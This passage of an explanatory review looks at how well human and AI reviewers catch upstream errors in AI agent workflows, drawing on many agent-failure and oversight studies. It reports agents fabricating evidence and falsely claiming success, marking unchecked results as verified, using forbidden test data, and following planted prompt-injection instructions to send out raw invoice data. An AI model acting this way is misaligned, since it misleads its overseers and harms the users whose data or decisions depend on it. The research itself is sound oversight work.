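The office might add a second reviewer instead. If each reviewer catches 20% of early errors, and each misses errors independently of the other, together they catch 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%, or about 22 of the 60. But each reviewer would also catch 20% if 12 of the 60 errors left a mark that any attentive reader notices and the other 48 left none. The second reviewer would then catch the same 12, and the office would pay for a second review without catching any more errors. A real office probably falls somewhere between these two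 cases, and the detection rate alone isn't enough to determine where.

When an error leaves no trace in the letter, the second reviewer sees the same letter with the same likelihood ratio of 1, so her odds that the income was misread don't change either. She could reject a fifth of all letters at random and "catch" a fifth of the misread incomes, but she would also reject a fifth of the correct letters. A detection rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate.

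Automated checks can have the same weakness. Suppose the office installs a program that recalculates each entitlement from the recorded income and compares the result with the letter. The two agree for the fortnightly payslip because both use the wrong income. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, measured this problem in the tests for an air traffic control simulator. Aircraft waiting to land fly a racetrack-shaped holding pattern, whose width is twice the radius of their turns. One planted fault changed a speed from 230 to 200 knots, which shrank the pattern by 24%. The test allowed a deviation of only 6%, but still passed because it computed the expected width from the same wrong speed.

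Canedo then changed the test to take its expected value from the published flight procedure and left the simulator alone. The tests caught 8 more of 46 planted faults. Making the opposite change to a different, healthy test lost 4 of 19. A check needs an expected value from a source that the fault can't affect. These results come from one system whose author also wrote the tests, but the mechanism doesn't depend on anything specific to aircraft.

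A second language model is a harder case because the only data it shares with the first is the file. Kurady and colleagues warn that two models with similar learned assumptions may make the same judgement, for example about whether a discrepancy matters. The second model's agreement then looks like confirmation. Kurady and colleagues would trust such a check only if it is independent of the original chain and tied to the text of the policy.

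### When reading the output is enough

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents' errors "cannot be reliably caught by reviewing outputs alone". This is sound as a general warning about agents, mainly because of the word "reliably". People often drop that word, which makes the claim false, because reviewers can sometimes catch upstream errors from the output.

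Some outputs can be checked without knowing how they were produced. If a program reports the factors of a large number, anyone can check them by multiplying, whatever mistakes the program made along the way. The same is true of a proof checked by a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every inference passes a small trusted core, the kernel. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on AI tools for economic theory, recommends proof assistants because verification should come from a source that "the prover cannot satisfy by agreement". Checking a prose proof by reading it is much less reliable, because a wrong proof can be fluent and plausible. On a 2025 benchmark of deliberately falsified theorems, the strongest model tested supplied a "proof" of the false statement about 29% of the time, and a kernel would have rejected all of those proofs.

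But the kernel checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement. If an earlier step left out a condition when translating the question, the result may be a valid proof of the wrong theorem, so someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original question. Similarly, the benefits office could prove that a letter applies the regulations correctly to the stated income, but if an earlier step got that income wrong, the claimant would still receive the wrong amount.

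Testing an output reveals an error only if the error would change the test's result. Code is easier to test than a benefits letter because reviewers can run it. Yet Wang and colleagues cite a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, in which participants were confident even as they missed silent defects. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could have exposed the defects.

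Output-only review can also catch an earlier error when the reviewer knows something that didn't come through the chain. For example, a caseworker who has dealt with the same employer before may know that it pays every two weeks, and that nobody in that job earns the weekly income the letter states. She could then spot an error that a new colleague would miss. The data processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because her knowledge came from outside the chain. The claimant is better placed than either of them to spot the error, at least if the letter states the income the office used. But he reads the letter after the office has sent it, and if it gives only the final amount, he would need to know the regulations to work backwards to the mistake.

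Finally, an error may make the output absurd enough for a reader to notice. If step 1 had recorded an annual salary as weekly income, the claimant would appear to earn 52 times his real wage, and almost any reader would question a letter quoting that figure. Treating the fortnightly payslip as weekly only doubles his wage, and because the wage is low, the doubled figure still looks ordinary. Automatic plausibility checks can also miss errors that produce plausible values. In an earlier series of 16 faulty sets of predictions, Yi and colleagues tested whether the stored data were intact and whether every probability lay between 0 and 1. These checks flagged none of the 16. Checksums that tested the arithmetic flagged all 16, with no false alarms in eight runs on healthy hardware.

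## Where do errors enter a chain, and how long do they stay hidden?

In the benefits office, the mistake happened at the first of five steps, and no later step corrected it. Researchers who have read the traces of failed agent runs likewise find that the errors that ruin a run mostly enter early, and that the agents then carry on for many steps as if nothing were wrong. The exact figures depend on which error a researcher counts, since a failed run often contains several.

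### Which mistake counts

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls a mistake in a failed run a *decisive error* if correcting that one step, and letting the later steps adjust, would make the run succeed. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. The misread payslip qualifies because, with the right income, the other four steps would have produced a correct letter.

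Three experts applied the test to Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. They spent 84 hours in total reading the logs, and each was unsure about 15–30% of the labels. The experts in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) needed about 31 minutes for a run of some 33 steps and 14 minutes for a run of about eight steps. Unlike the caseworker, the Who&When experts had the complete log and knew that each run had failed.

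Another approach is to classify the failures. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and Pan (2025) collected more than 1,600 traces from seven agent frameworks and developed MAST, a list of failure types, from a close reading of 150 traces. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the list has 14 types in three groups, with about 42% of failures in the specification of the task or roles, 37% in misalignment between agents, and 21% in verification. Human annotators agreed well on the labels. *Aegis* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

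A MAST label describes a symptom, which can have many causes. Wang and colleagues gave the label "incorrect verification" to 44 failed runs and traced them to 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, six garbled handoffs, four misread observations and two defective task descriptions. Someone who knew only that the last check had failed wouldn't know what that check should have tested.

### Early errors, late symptoms

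Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, looking for the earliest error that contributed to each failure. In the 88 runs from Who&When, the median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. The median gap between the error and its symptom was 67% of the run, or 5.5 steps, and the longest was 126 steps. In 37 of the 88 runs, the error came before the step that human experts had marked as decisive. Usually a plan or fact sheet already contained a wrong assumption, and an agent acted on it at the "decisive" step.

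Looking for the earliest relevant mistake biases these figures towards early steps. The symptom is defined as the step where the system delivers its failing output or the run ends, so the 67% measures how far an error travelled, not how long it was undetectable.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems. It covers 1,794 runs by coding agents that work through typed commands, 1,184 of which failed. For each failed run, the researchers marked the error that determined the outcome, even if it wasn't the first, and the first observable sign of trouble. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. Half of the failed runs had made the decisive error by step 7; half were past recovery (meaning only that the agent never did recover) by about step 12; and half had shown an outward sign by about step 16. An AI model drafted the labels, but two people reviewed every failed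 run and settled each label, with high agreement. This makes the study the stronger evidence on timing, although its agents used 2025 models that passed only 19–45% of the tasks.

Bansal and Balaji (2026), in *OpenDiscoveryTrace*, report that errors began even earlier for agents doing scientific tasks. Of the 116 runs with at least one error, 68.1% had their first error at the first tool call. They warn that the set-up may partly explain this, because the first substantial action was typically a tool call. The median run also had only two steps, which left little room for a late error. They counted errors that produced an error message or that the model itself remarked on, so their figure is of little use for judging how early hidden errors occur.

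The errors were often avoidable. In 42% of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the error was a wrong decision despite adequate information, and in 26% an agent made something up, such as a lookup it had never performed. In another 11%, an agent misread or dropped an observation, such as the fortnightly payslip. These misread or dropped observations preceded the failure by a median of 8.5 steps, compared with five for fabrications, though the groups are small (10 and 25 runs). In ten runs the error came before any real work, because a managing agent had garbled the task or replaced it with another, and its team answered the wrong question. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that in 58% of failed runs the agent already had access to the information it needed. The most common cause, at 31%, was an assumption that the agent hadn't checked.

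### A website in the wrong folder

One run in Zhao and colleagues' collection shows how such an assumption can stay hidden. An agent had to build a website inside a code repository, a folder in which the program Git tracks changes.

1. At step 2, the agent searched for the repository and issued a command to move into it. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent took the silence for success.
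2. At step 6, it tried to set up a branch, a separate line of work in the repository. Again nothing appeared on the screen, and the agent started building the site.
3. From step 7 to step 22, it wrote every page in the wrong folder. None of these 16 steps produced an error message.
4. At step 23, it asked Git to record the finished pages and got the reply that this was not a repository.

The error was 21 steps old by then. A supervisor who opened the pages at step 22 would probably have seen a complete website, because only the files' location was wrong. Printing the current folder at step 3 would have exposed the error.

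Git eventually refused to continue, but some chains, including the benefits workflow, never reach a step that can fail in this way.

### Evidence that nobody used

The trace itself often contains evidence that contradicts the error. Wang and colleagues found such evidence before the failure in 68 of their 95 runs (72%), and in 32 of these it was already there when the error entered. In 60 of the 68 (88%), the evidence had reached an agent, but no agent acted on it. In 41 of those 60 runs no agent mentioned it, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

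Handoffs between agents probably help keep errors hidden. For *EAIR* (2026), an AI auditor examined 100 of the MAST traces. Across frameworks, agents repeatedly passed on work without mentioning their errors or doubts, and the next agent treated the result as an established fact or a completed step.

Noticing an error rarely helped. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, and agents responded in 34, usually by retrying or making a new plan. No response fully removed the faulty state, and only four removed part of it. A new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so the agent repeated the same loop in a different form.

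Yi and colleagues saw something similar in their drug-screening experiment. Once the agent had read faulty scores, replacing the file with correct ones repaired none of the 39 decisions that the fault had changed. Restoring the agent to its state before it read the scores, and then giving it certified ones, repaired all 39. Similarly, if somebody corrects the income entry after step 3 of the benefits workflow, the letter will still be wrong unless the later steps run again.

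Restoring an agent's earlier state isn't always enough, however. Wang and colleagues judged that it would have sufficed in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, and a restored agent would have repeated it. Restoring an agent also doesn't undo what it has done to other systems. The agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" took 98 actions, of which only the renaming and the message to the wrong colleague changed anything outside the agent. It received two observations that showed what had happened and used neither. The account still had the false name when the run ended.

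Zhao and colleagues found at least one error in 71% of successful runs. Outward signs of error were about as common in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%), but the agent reacted to at least one sign in time in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. This is a correlation, and some errors may be easier to fix than others. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success with made-up evidence, mostly after the run could no longer be saved.

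### What could have caught the errors?

Wang and colleagues also recorded which remedies could have addressed each error. A separate judge reading the evidence that the agents had ignored could have addressed errors in 70 of the 95 runs, and a task description with limits fixed at the start could have done so in 64. Human review could have addressed errors in 31 runs, but it was not the most direct remedy in any of them.

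These numbers are the judgments of an AI model. Separate instances of Claude each followed a written protocol to read one run and judge what would have helped. The study did not measure how well human review performs, because none of the original runs involved a human reviewer and nobody reran the agents with any of the remedies in place. It also did not check agreement with human annotators, although the step Claude identified as the error's origin was within one step of the earlier human label in 59% of the Who&When runs.

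AI and human annotators both miss errors. For *MASIF* (2026), two people audited 45 runs in which an AI judge had already marked the "implicit failures". Together they found 21 more, in 11 of the runs, but only five of the 21 were found by both.

Hindsight is another reason for caution, because Claude was reading runs already known to have failed, which makes contradictions easier to recognise. Zhao and colleagues tested a monitor without that advantage, a second AI model that read only the beginning of a run and judged whether it was already past recovery. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18% of the doomed runs when given just the task's name, and 29% when also given the main requirements. It seldom gave a warning while there was still time to recover. The "unused evidence" in 72% of failed runs may therefore have been much harder to spot while the work was under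 way.

Using a text search rather than anyone's judgement, Wang and colleagues found that the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 long runs in Who&When. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of those 25.

### Right answers from wrong steps

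Studies of failed runs leave out errors in runs that still reach a correct result. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) distinguished *final-answer error* from *trace error*, a mistake in the working. It argued that a low rate of wrong answers is good enough when people can quickly validate an answer, but not when they need the working in order to rely on it.

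More recently, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examined 237 solutions to hard physics questions by three models released in 2026. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained a false step. Most of these false steps did no harm: the model repaired the mistake or was only exploring (8), made it in a side remark (7), or made a calculation slip that didn't affect the answer (7).

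In the other two, the model reached the right answer by luck. Part of one question asked whether the last of three quantities goes up or down when a player puts a mute on a violin's bridge. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases, but the quantity was a resonance frequency, which goes down because the mute adds mass. Eight AI monitors then looked for errors in all the solutions. Telling them the correct answer made them much better at catching solutions with wrong answers, but there was no evidence that it helped with these 24.

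Other studies have defined a faulty process more broadly. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) scored how well correct maths answers followed the necessary steps. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) looked for "lucky passes", in which a coding agent reached working code through blind retries or without checking its work. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) and *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined customer-service agents that had completed their task but might have broken the rules on the way.

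| Study | Successes examined | What counted as a fault | Share with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* | 996 maths answers | low score for the steps | 6.6% |
| Sahoo and colleagues | 1,136 coding runs | disorderly or unchecked work | 10.7% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 154 physics answers | any false step | 15.6% |
| Cao and colleagues | customer-service runs of three models | broken rules, false statements, ignored requests | 27–78%, depending on the model |
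| Zhao and colleagues | 610 coding runs | any error, later overcome | 71% |
| *Willful Disobedience* | 58 customer-service runs | any breach of procedure | 83% |

The range mainly reflects differences in definition. The 83% comes from an old model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and many of the breaches were as minor as writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. Cao and colleagues' result is more worrying for an office that checks only outcomes. Their agents left the database in the right state but misstated the company's policy, invented details such as prices, or took actions that the rules forbade. An AI judge flagged these cases, and the researchers checked all 131 from the airline tasks by hand and confirmed about 94%.

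A correct answer can also hide a broken tool. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave models a calculator that returned a wrong value in about 15% of calls. In one run it returned 5 for 2 × 3. The model continued with 6, without repeating the calculation or mentioning the discrepancy, and its final answer was right. Depending on the model, this kind of silent correction occurred in 10–85% of the faults whose effect the researchers could determine. The models could do this because they can do simple arithmetic themselves. On chemistry questions that depended on values from a database, none ever rechecked the calculator.

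### The same verdict from different evidence

A verdict can stay the same while the evidence behind it changes. In another experiment, Yi and colleagues had an agent search scientific abstracts, decide whether they supported a claim, and cite sentences as evidence. The agent received search scores from either a healthy processor or a faulty one. One claim concerned how reactive oxygen molecules activate a particular protein when nerve cells die. The model Gemma 3 4B correctly answered "support" in both cases, but neither sentence it cited supports the claim. With the healthy scores it cited a sentence about autophagy, the process by which cells recycle their own parts, and with the faulty scores it cited one about sensing the size of microbes.

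This shows that such a change can happen, but not that it is common. Yi and colleagues used two small models and picked 27 cases in which the fault had changed the top search results. The citations changed reliably in three cases for one model and four for the other, and these involved only two claims. In a larger set that they hadn't selected this way, the citations differed in 5 of 382 comparisons between faulty and healthy scores, and in 8 of 382 between two runs with the same healthy scores.

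## How often do reviewers miss such errors when they check only the result?

In a few experiments, some reviewers saw little more than an agent's result while others saw the steps behind it, and researchers counted the errors each group caught. In the closest test, people with an ordinary chat window missed the error in 16 of 23 cases, while people who also had a diagram of the agent's steps missed it in 8 of 23. These rates don't apply directly to a benefits office, because they depend heavily on which errors the researchers chose and what the comparison group could see.

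### Reviewing an agent's office work

In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran that test with Trace2Flow, a tool that turns the trace of a finished run into a diagram. Each box is a step, and the arrows show which earlier results it uses. A reviewer can click on a box to see the step's inputs and outputs, or run the step again. The 20 participants all used AI agents at least once a week. Each reviewed some runs with the diagram and some without, which gave 23 sessions of each kind.

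The tasks were screening job applicants, sorting news articles, cataloguing books and processing customer reviews. The researchers gave an agent each task several times with different prompts. Rather than planting an error, they picked a run that had gone wrong and replayed it to every participant assigned to that task. In two of the four tasks the agent had made a mistake along the way, and in the other two it had followed a wrong prompt, so all four errors were upstream errors. Participants had to say whether the agent had completed the task successfully.

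They gave the right answer in 7 of 23 sessions (30%) with the chat window and 15 of 23 (65%) with the diagram. The difference was statistically significant in a model that accounted for variation between tasks and between people, but its size is very uncertain. The model's estimate and standard error imply that the diagram multiplied the odds of a correct answer by between about 2 and 100.

Participants in the chat sessions had more than the output to review. They also had a description of the task, the prompt and a checklist of the agent's progress, which is more than the caseworker in the benefits office gets with her letter. Every run also contained an error, so the study couldn't measure false alarms, and part of the improvement could have come from the diagram making people more suspicious in general.

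### Where the diagram helped

The results varied a lot between tasks:

| Task | What went wrong | Correct with chat | Correct with diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | The prompt swapped the destinations of two groups of articles | 1 of 6 (17%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Books | The prompt left out the separate list of non-fiction | 4 of 6 (67%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| Customer reviews | The agent added old reviews again along with the new ones | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
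| Job applicants | The agent accepted a fictional place as European | 2 of 6 (33%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |

In the news task, the agent was supposed to post summaries of the articles on one technical topic to Slack, a workplace chat service, and store the other articles in a spreadsheet. The prompt swapped the two groups. In the diagram, the arrow from the relevant articles led to the spreadsheet, and five of six participants noticed the problem.

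The result contained evidence of this error too, since the summaries on Slack were about the wrong subjects. Five of the six people with only the chat window still missed it. The interviews suggest that this was because people often checked that the expected files and entries were there, but not whether the contents were right. One participant had seen three CVs in a folder and three rows in the final sheet, one of them marked "fit", and assumed that the agent had done its job. The participant compared this to trusting the summary on a bank statement without checking each entry. So the output hid some of the errors that people missed in this experiment, but they could have found others by reading it closely.

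The book task should have produced a third sheet, for non-fiction. A whole branch was missing from the diagram, and everyone who had the diagram gave the right answer. The error in the customer reviews task was harder to see. The agent had read the list of reviews already on file but never used it to filter out the old ones. The diagram showed both steps, and the only clue was the missing arrow between them. Four of the six people who had the diagram overlooked this.

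The diagram barely helped reviewers find the mistake in the job applicant task. The agent had taken the right steps in the right order: it read each CV, compared it with the criteria and recorded a verdict. To find the mistake, a reviewer had to doubt that a particular place existed, and one more person out of six did so with the diagram than without it.

The fortnightly payslip is most like this last case. A diagram of the five steps would look normal to the caseworker, and would help her only if it led her to open the first box and check the payslip.

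Each cell had only five or six sessions, so these differences between tasks are suggestive at best. If the diagram made no difference, a gap as large as the one in the news task would turn up about 8% of the time.

### Checking one thing against another

Wu and colleagues also used screen recordings to see how participants reached their answers. In ten of the chat sessions, participants looked only at the output, and just one of these sessions ended in a correct answer. In 23 sessions across both conditions, participants *cross-checked*, meaning they compared one source with another, such as the prompt with the finished spreadsheet. Of these, 17 ended in a correct answer.

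The gap between 10% and 74% is larger than the gap between the chat window and the diagram, but it is weaker evidence about causes. The researchers decided who got the diagram in which session, whereas the participants chose whether to cross-check. Careful people may be more likely to compare sources and also better at spotting errors for other reasons. People may also start comparing sources because something already looks odd. An office that tells its output-only reviewers to cross-check therefore shouldn't expect their success rate to rise from 10% to 74%.

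Still, the details fit the idea that comparison matters more than the diagram as such:

| What participants did | Chat | Diagram |
|---|---|---|
| No visible checking | 0 of 3 | – |
| Looked only at the output | 1 of 10 | – |
| Looked only at the diagram | – | 0 of 2 |
| Looked at both, without comparing sources | – | 4 of 8 |
| Cross-checked | 6 of 10 | 11 of 13 |

People who cross-checked without a diagram were right in 60% of sessions, nearly as often as the whole diagram group (65%). Both people who studied only the diagram were wrong. As with Canedo's simulator tests, a comparison is useful only if it includes a source that the error didn't affect. In the news task, for instance, the swapped prompt matches the agent's steps exactly and conflicts only with the original task description.

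### Auditing research reports

The largest difference comes from a test of AI reviewers. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built a system that plans and carries out scientific data analysis and saves a record of every step. They took 50 claims from the system's report on classifying variable stars and altered 25 to make the research look better, for example by inflating an effect or deleting a stated limitation. They did this with five different selections of claims. An AI auditor, GPT-5.6-Sol, then labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

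The auditor's F1 score combines precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of flagged claims that had been altered, and *recall*, or the detection rate, is the share of altered claims that the auditor flagged.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. The auditor's F1 was 0.965 with the trace and 0.268 with only the report.

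The lower F1 score, 0.268, is worse than the 0.67 the auditor would have got by flagging all 50 claims, which gives a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. If all its flags were right, it flagged about 4 of the 25 altered claims. The scoring probably explains much of this. Only "misrepresented" counted as a detection, so the auditor got no credit for answering "uncertain", even though that is a sensible answer when evidence is lacking. The result shows that the report alone gave the auditor little evidence, but not that the auditor judged the false claims to be true.

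Queen and colleagues also tested only for mistakes made at the last step of the five-step chain, when the system writes up what it found, and not for upstream errors. They altered the report after the analysis had finished, so the trace still contained the correct version of every claim. Anyone who found the right place in the trace would see the contradiction. In the benefits office, by contrast, the record itself is wrong and agrees with the letter.

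Auditors who had the trace still missed some errors. The researchers ran the same test on reports and traces from two other systems, and auditors scored lower. One altered report gave the share of stars with data in a certain colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six auditors caught the error, because the obvious summary file didn't contain the true figure and only pointed to another file that did.

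### Eight people and 36 errors

Queen and colleagues then ran a similar test with human reviewers. They had an AI write a paper about a study of protein mutations and put 36 errors into it, after discarding candidates that were too obvious or nearly impossible to find. Eight machine-learning researchers each had an hour to review the paper. Four, chosen at random, had the paper and all the code. The other four also had the saved record of the research and an AI assistant that could search it and answer questions.

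The reviewers with the assistant found an average of 3.50 planted errors each, while the four with only the paper and code found an average of 0.25, or one error in total.

The experiment can't show how much of this fourteenfold improvement came from the fuller record, because the group that had it also had an AI to read it. The researchers had told the code group not to use any AI tools. A third group with an AI assistant but only the paper and code would have helped separate the two effects. The code group also had much more than a final output, since the code shows how the system produced its results. Its poor score is evidence that people struggle to use that much material in an hour, not evidence about output-only review.

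Even the better-equipped reviewers missed about 90% of the planted errors. Nineteen of their 33 findings didn't match any planted error, and neither did 20 of the code group's 21 findings. These aren't necessarily false alarms, because an AI-written paper may have had faults that nobody planted.

The audits did find some real upstream errors. In the protein study, the assistant traced a set of stored predictions back to test data that the agent had downloaded despite instructions to avoid it. The researchers restored the system to its state before that round, tightened its restrictions and reran the rest. In a genetics study, an audit found that the agent had treated genes as members of the same family because their names began with the same letters, which made that round's conclusion unreliable. These cases resemble the payslip example much more than the planted errors do, but they are anecdotes,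 with no comparison group and no count of the errors that the audits missed.

### Reviewing code

Reviewers of a software change usually look at the *diff*, a list of the lines added and removed. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, tested whether AI reviewers find more problems if they can also read the trace of the coding agent that made the change. The study used 339 changes and 882 problems that another AI had listed by comparing each change with a reference solution.

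Reviewers who had the diff and the surrounding code found 23.0% of the listed problems on average. When they also had the full trace, they found 25.9%. The gain wasn't consistent, as the detection rate fell slightly in two of the six combinations of coding agent and review software. One reason may be that the reviewers opened only about 10% of the trace. When they first had to turn the trace into a list of questions tied to specific evidence, they found 30.4%.

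In one case, a trace helped a reviewer find an error. An agent was adding a feature to a program that converts data from one format to another. Developers can register their own conversion rules, and the agent wrote in its trace that the new feature would still follow them. To test this, the reviewer registered a rule that always returned 999 and ran the new feature. It returned 1, so the agent's assumption was wrong. Anyone who saw only the diff would have had to think of that test without the hint from the trace.

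The organised version of the trace helped most with serious problems. For the 51 problems that explained why a change had failed its official tests, the detection rate rose from 22.9% to 40.4%. Some of this improvement may come from knowing what the code was supposed to do, because the trace included the original description of the task, which diff-only reviewers didn't have. In every combination, diff-only reviewers still found some problems that reviewers with the organised trace missed.

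Some agents rewrite their own reusable instructions as they gain experience, and an edit that helps with a new task can break an old one. In *Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026), eighteen graduate students in software engineering made 1,080 judgements about whether such edits were safe. They accepted harmful edits at a reported rate of 18.0% when they saw only the diff, 12.1% when they also saw three traces, and 7.4% when they saw automated test results instead of the traces. They also wrongly rejected fewer good edits (24.6%, 15.9% and 6.8%), which suggests that the extra information didn't just make them more suspicious. However, the rates in the published table don't add up in any standard way, so only their direction deserves much weight.

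### A near-null result, and a saving in time

Seeing more of the steps doesn't always lead to better results. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) compared an ordinary spreadsheet agent, which delivered a finished sheet, with one that paused after each step so that users could inspect or change it. Average task success was 0.53 with the step-by-step version and 0.50 with the ordinary one. Participants noticed 2.12 and 1.75 problems per session, respectively, though these counts seem to include problems that the tool itself flagged. The paper gives no significance test for either difference.

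The study had only 16 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Participants gave richer explanations of what the agent had done when they used the step-by-step version, and said they felt more in control, but neither result shows that they caught more errors.

The timing of checks can affect how long a task takes, even if people catch every error. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. Checking at chosen points along the way, instead of only at the end, cut the average time to finish a task correctly by 13.5%. It saved about 29% when the error came early but took 4.5% longer when the error came late. The experiment measured time, so it doesn't show whether people would have missed fewer errors.

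A smaller preliminary study in the same paper is more relevant to detection. In three runs of the cooking game, participants could see that the result was wrong and had the run's full history, but they couldn't identify the first mistake. The agent had carried on after the mistake, and participants had expected it to correct itself. A reviewer can therefore reject a bad result without knowing which step to fix.

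### How strong is the evidence?

Four of the comparisons can be put on a common scale, the share of errors that reviewers missed:

| Comparison | Reviewers | Missed with less information | Missed with more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 20 people | 70% | 35% |
| Queen and colleagues | 8 people | 99% | 90% |
| Yi, Qian and colleagues | 18 people | 18% | 12% |
| Luo and colleagues | AI models | 77% | 74% |

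Reviewers with less information missed between 18% and 99% of errors in these experiments, so the results don't support a general figure. The range is partly due to differences between the tasks. Someone who has to accept or reject a single edit will be right fairly often by guessing, whereas someone looking for 36 errors in a long paper has to find each of them.

The direction is more consistent. Average detection improved with more information in all four comparisons, and Shin's small test of raters who read only an assistant's account of its work suggests the same. But the human samples are small and consist mostly of students, researchers and regular users of AI. None of the experiments involved caseworkers, doctors or auditors judging the kind of case they handle every day. These professionals might do better because they know more about what a normal case looks like, or worse because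 they see hundreds of cases and few contain an error.

The evidence is strong enough to reject the assumption that reviewers who see only the result will usually notice earlier errors. It is much weaker on how many more errors they would catch if they saw the steps. Measuring that properly would require an experiment that mixes errors that really arose in earlier steps with correct cases, and varies only whether reviewers can see the steps. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) proposes a similar study of agent-written code as future work. Reviewers would see the diff alone, the raw trace, or selected evidence from the trace, and the main measure would be how often they approved incorrect changes.

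## Does showing reviewers every step solve the problem?

Reviewers who can see every step miss fewer errors, but they still miss many. A small mistake is easy to overlook in a long trace, and some of what an agent writes about its own work is false. People also accept wrong answers even when they can see evidence that the answers are wrong.

### What a full log adds

Many agents ask a person for permission before they do something consequential. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied how well people handle such requests. In their main example, a user wants an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent follows instructions that an attacker planted in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the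 auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary. The request is harmful only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

The researchers recruited 80 volunteers and gave each of them one of four interfaces. Everyone judged six harmful requests and six harmless ones.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
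|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Reviewers with the full log still approved nearly a third of the harmful requests. They took more than twice as long as those with the short description, and rated the work as much more demanding. The log may not account for all of the improvement, because the same interface also added the user's instructions. A reviewer who doesn't know that the user wanted only totals has little reason to object to raw rows.

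The last interface joined the relevant steps in one statement without adding new facts. For example, one statement was that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. Reviewers who had this statement approved fewer harmful requests than those with the log, by an adjusted estimate of 7.9 percentage points, but the difference is uncertain (95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 more). For harmful requests that depended on a connection across several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with each interface.

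### Long traces and reasonable steps

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how people read traces. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm, using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its trace shows the plan, each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

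In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common reason, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three got the correct answer. In another task, the log listed three items as added to a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, although the cart in the browser held only two of them.

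Most participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive. Eight of the 12 either focused on the final result or checked further only when something in it looked wrong. A reviewer who opens the trace only when a letter looks odd would never open it in the fortnightly payslip case.

The second study tried three shorter displays of a finished run:

- a flowchart of the agent's actions
- a written explanation with links to screenshots
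- a checklist of the task's requirements, with a list of the assumptions the agent had made

When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the explanation and 65% with the checklist. Each display came with different tasks and only two wrong answers, so these figures are weak evidence about which display is best. Participants' comments about their mistakes are more informative. Six had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed sensible, and one of them wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable".

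A sensible sequence of steps can still contain a serious mistake in any one of them, so a flowchart of the benefits workflow could reassure the caseworker even though step 1 had recorded the wrong pay period.

For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist and the assumptions to highlighted passages in the full trace. Each participant judged four answers with this new interface and four with the ordinary trace, and half of the answers in each set were wrong.

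They reported the results as *Hedges' g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the typical spread of the individual results:

g = correction × (average with the new interface − average with the old one) ÷ standard deviation

The correction shrinks the figure slightly to allow for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A minus sign here means that the new interface gave the lower average.

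| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 |
| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 |
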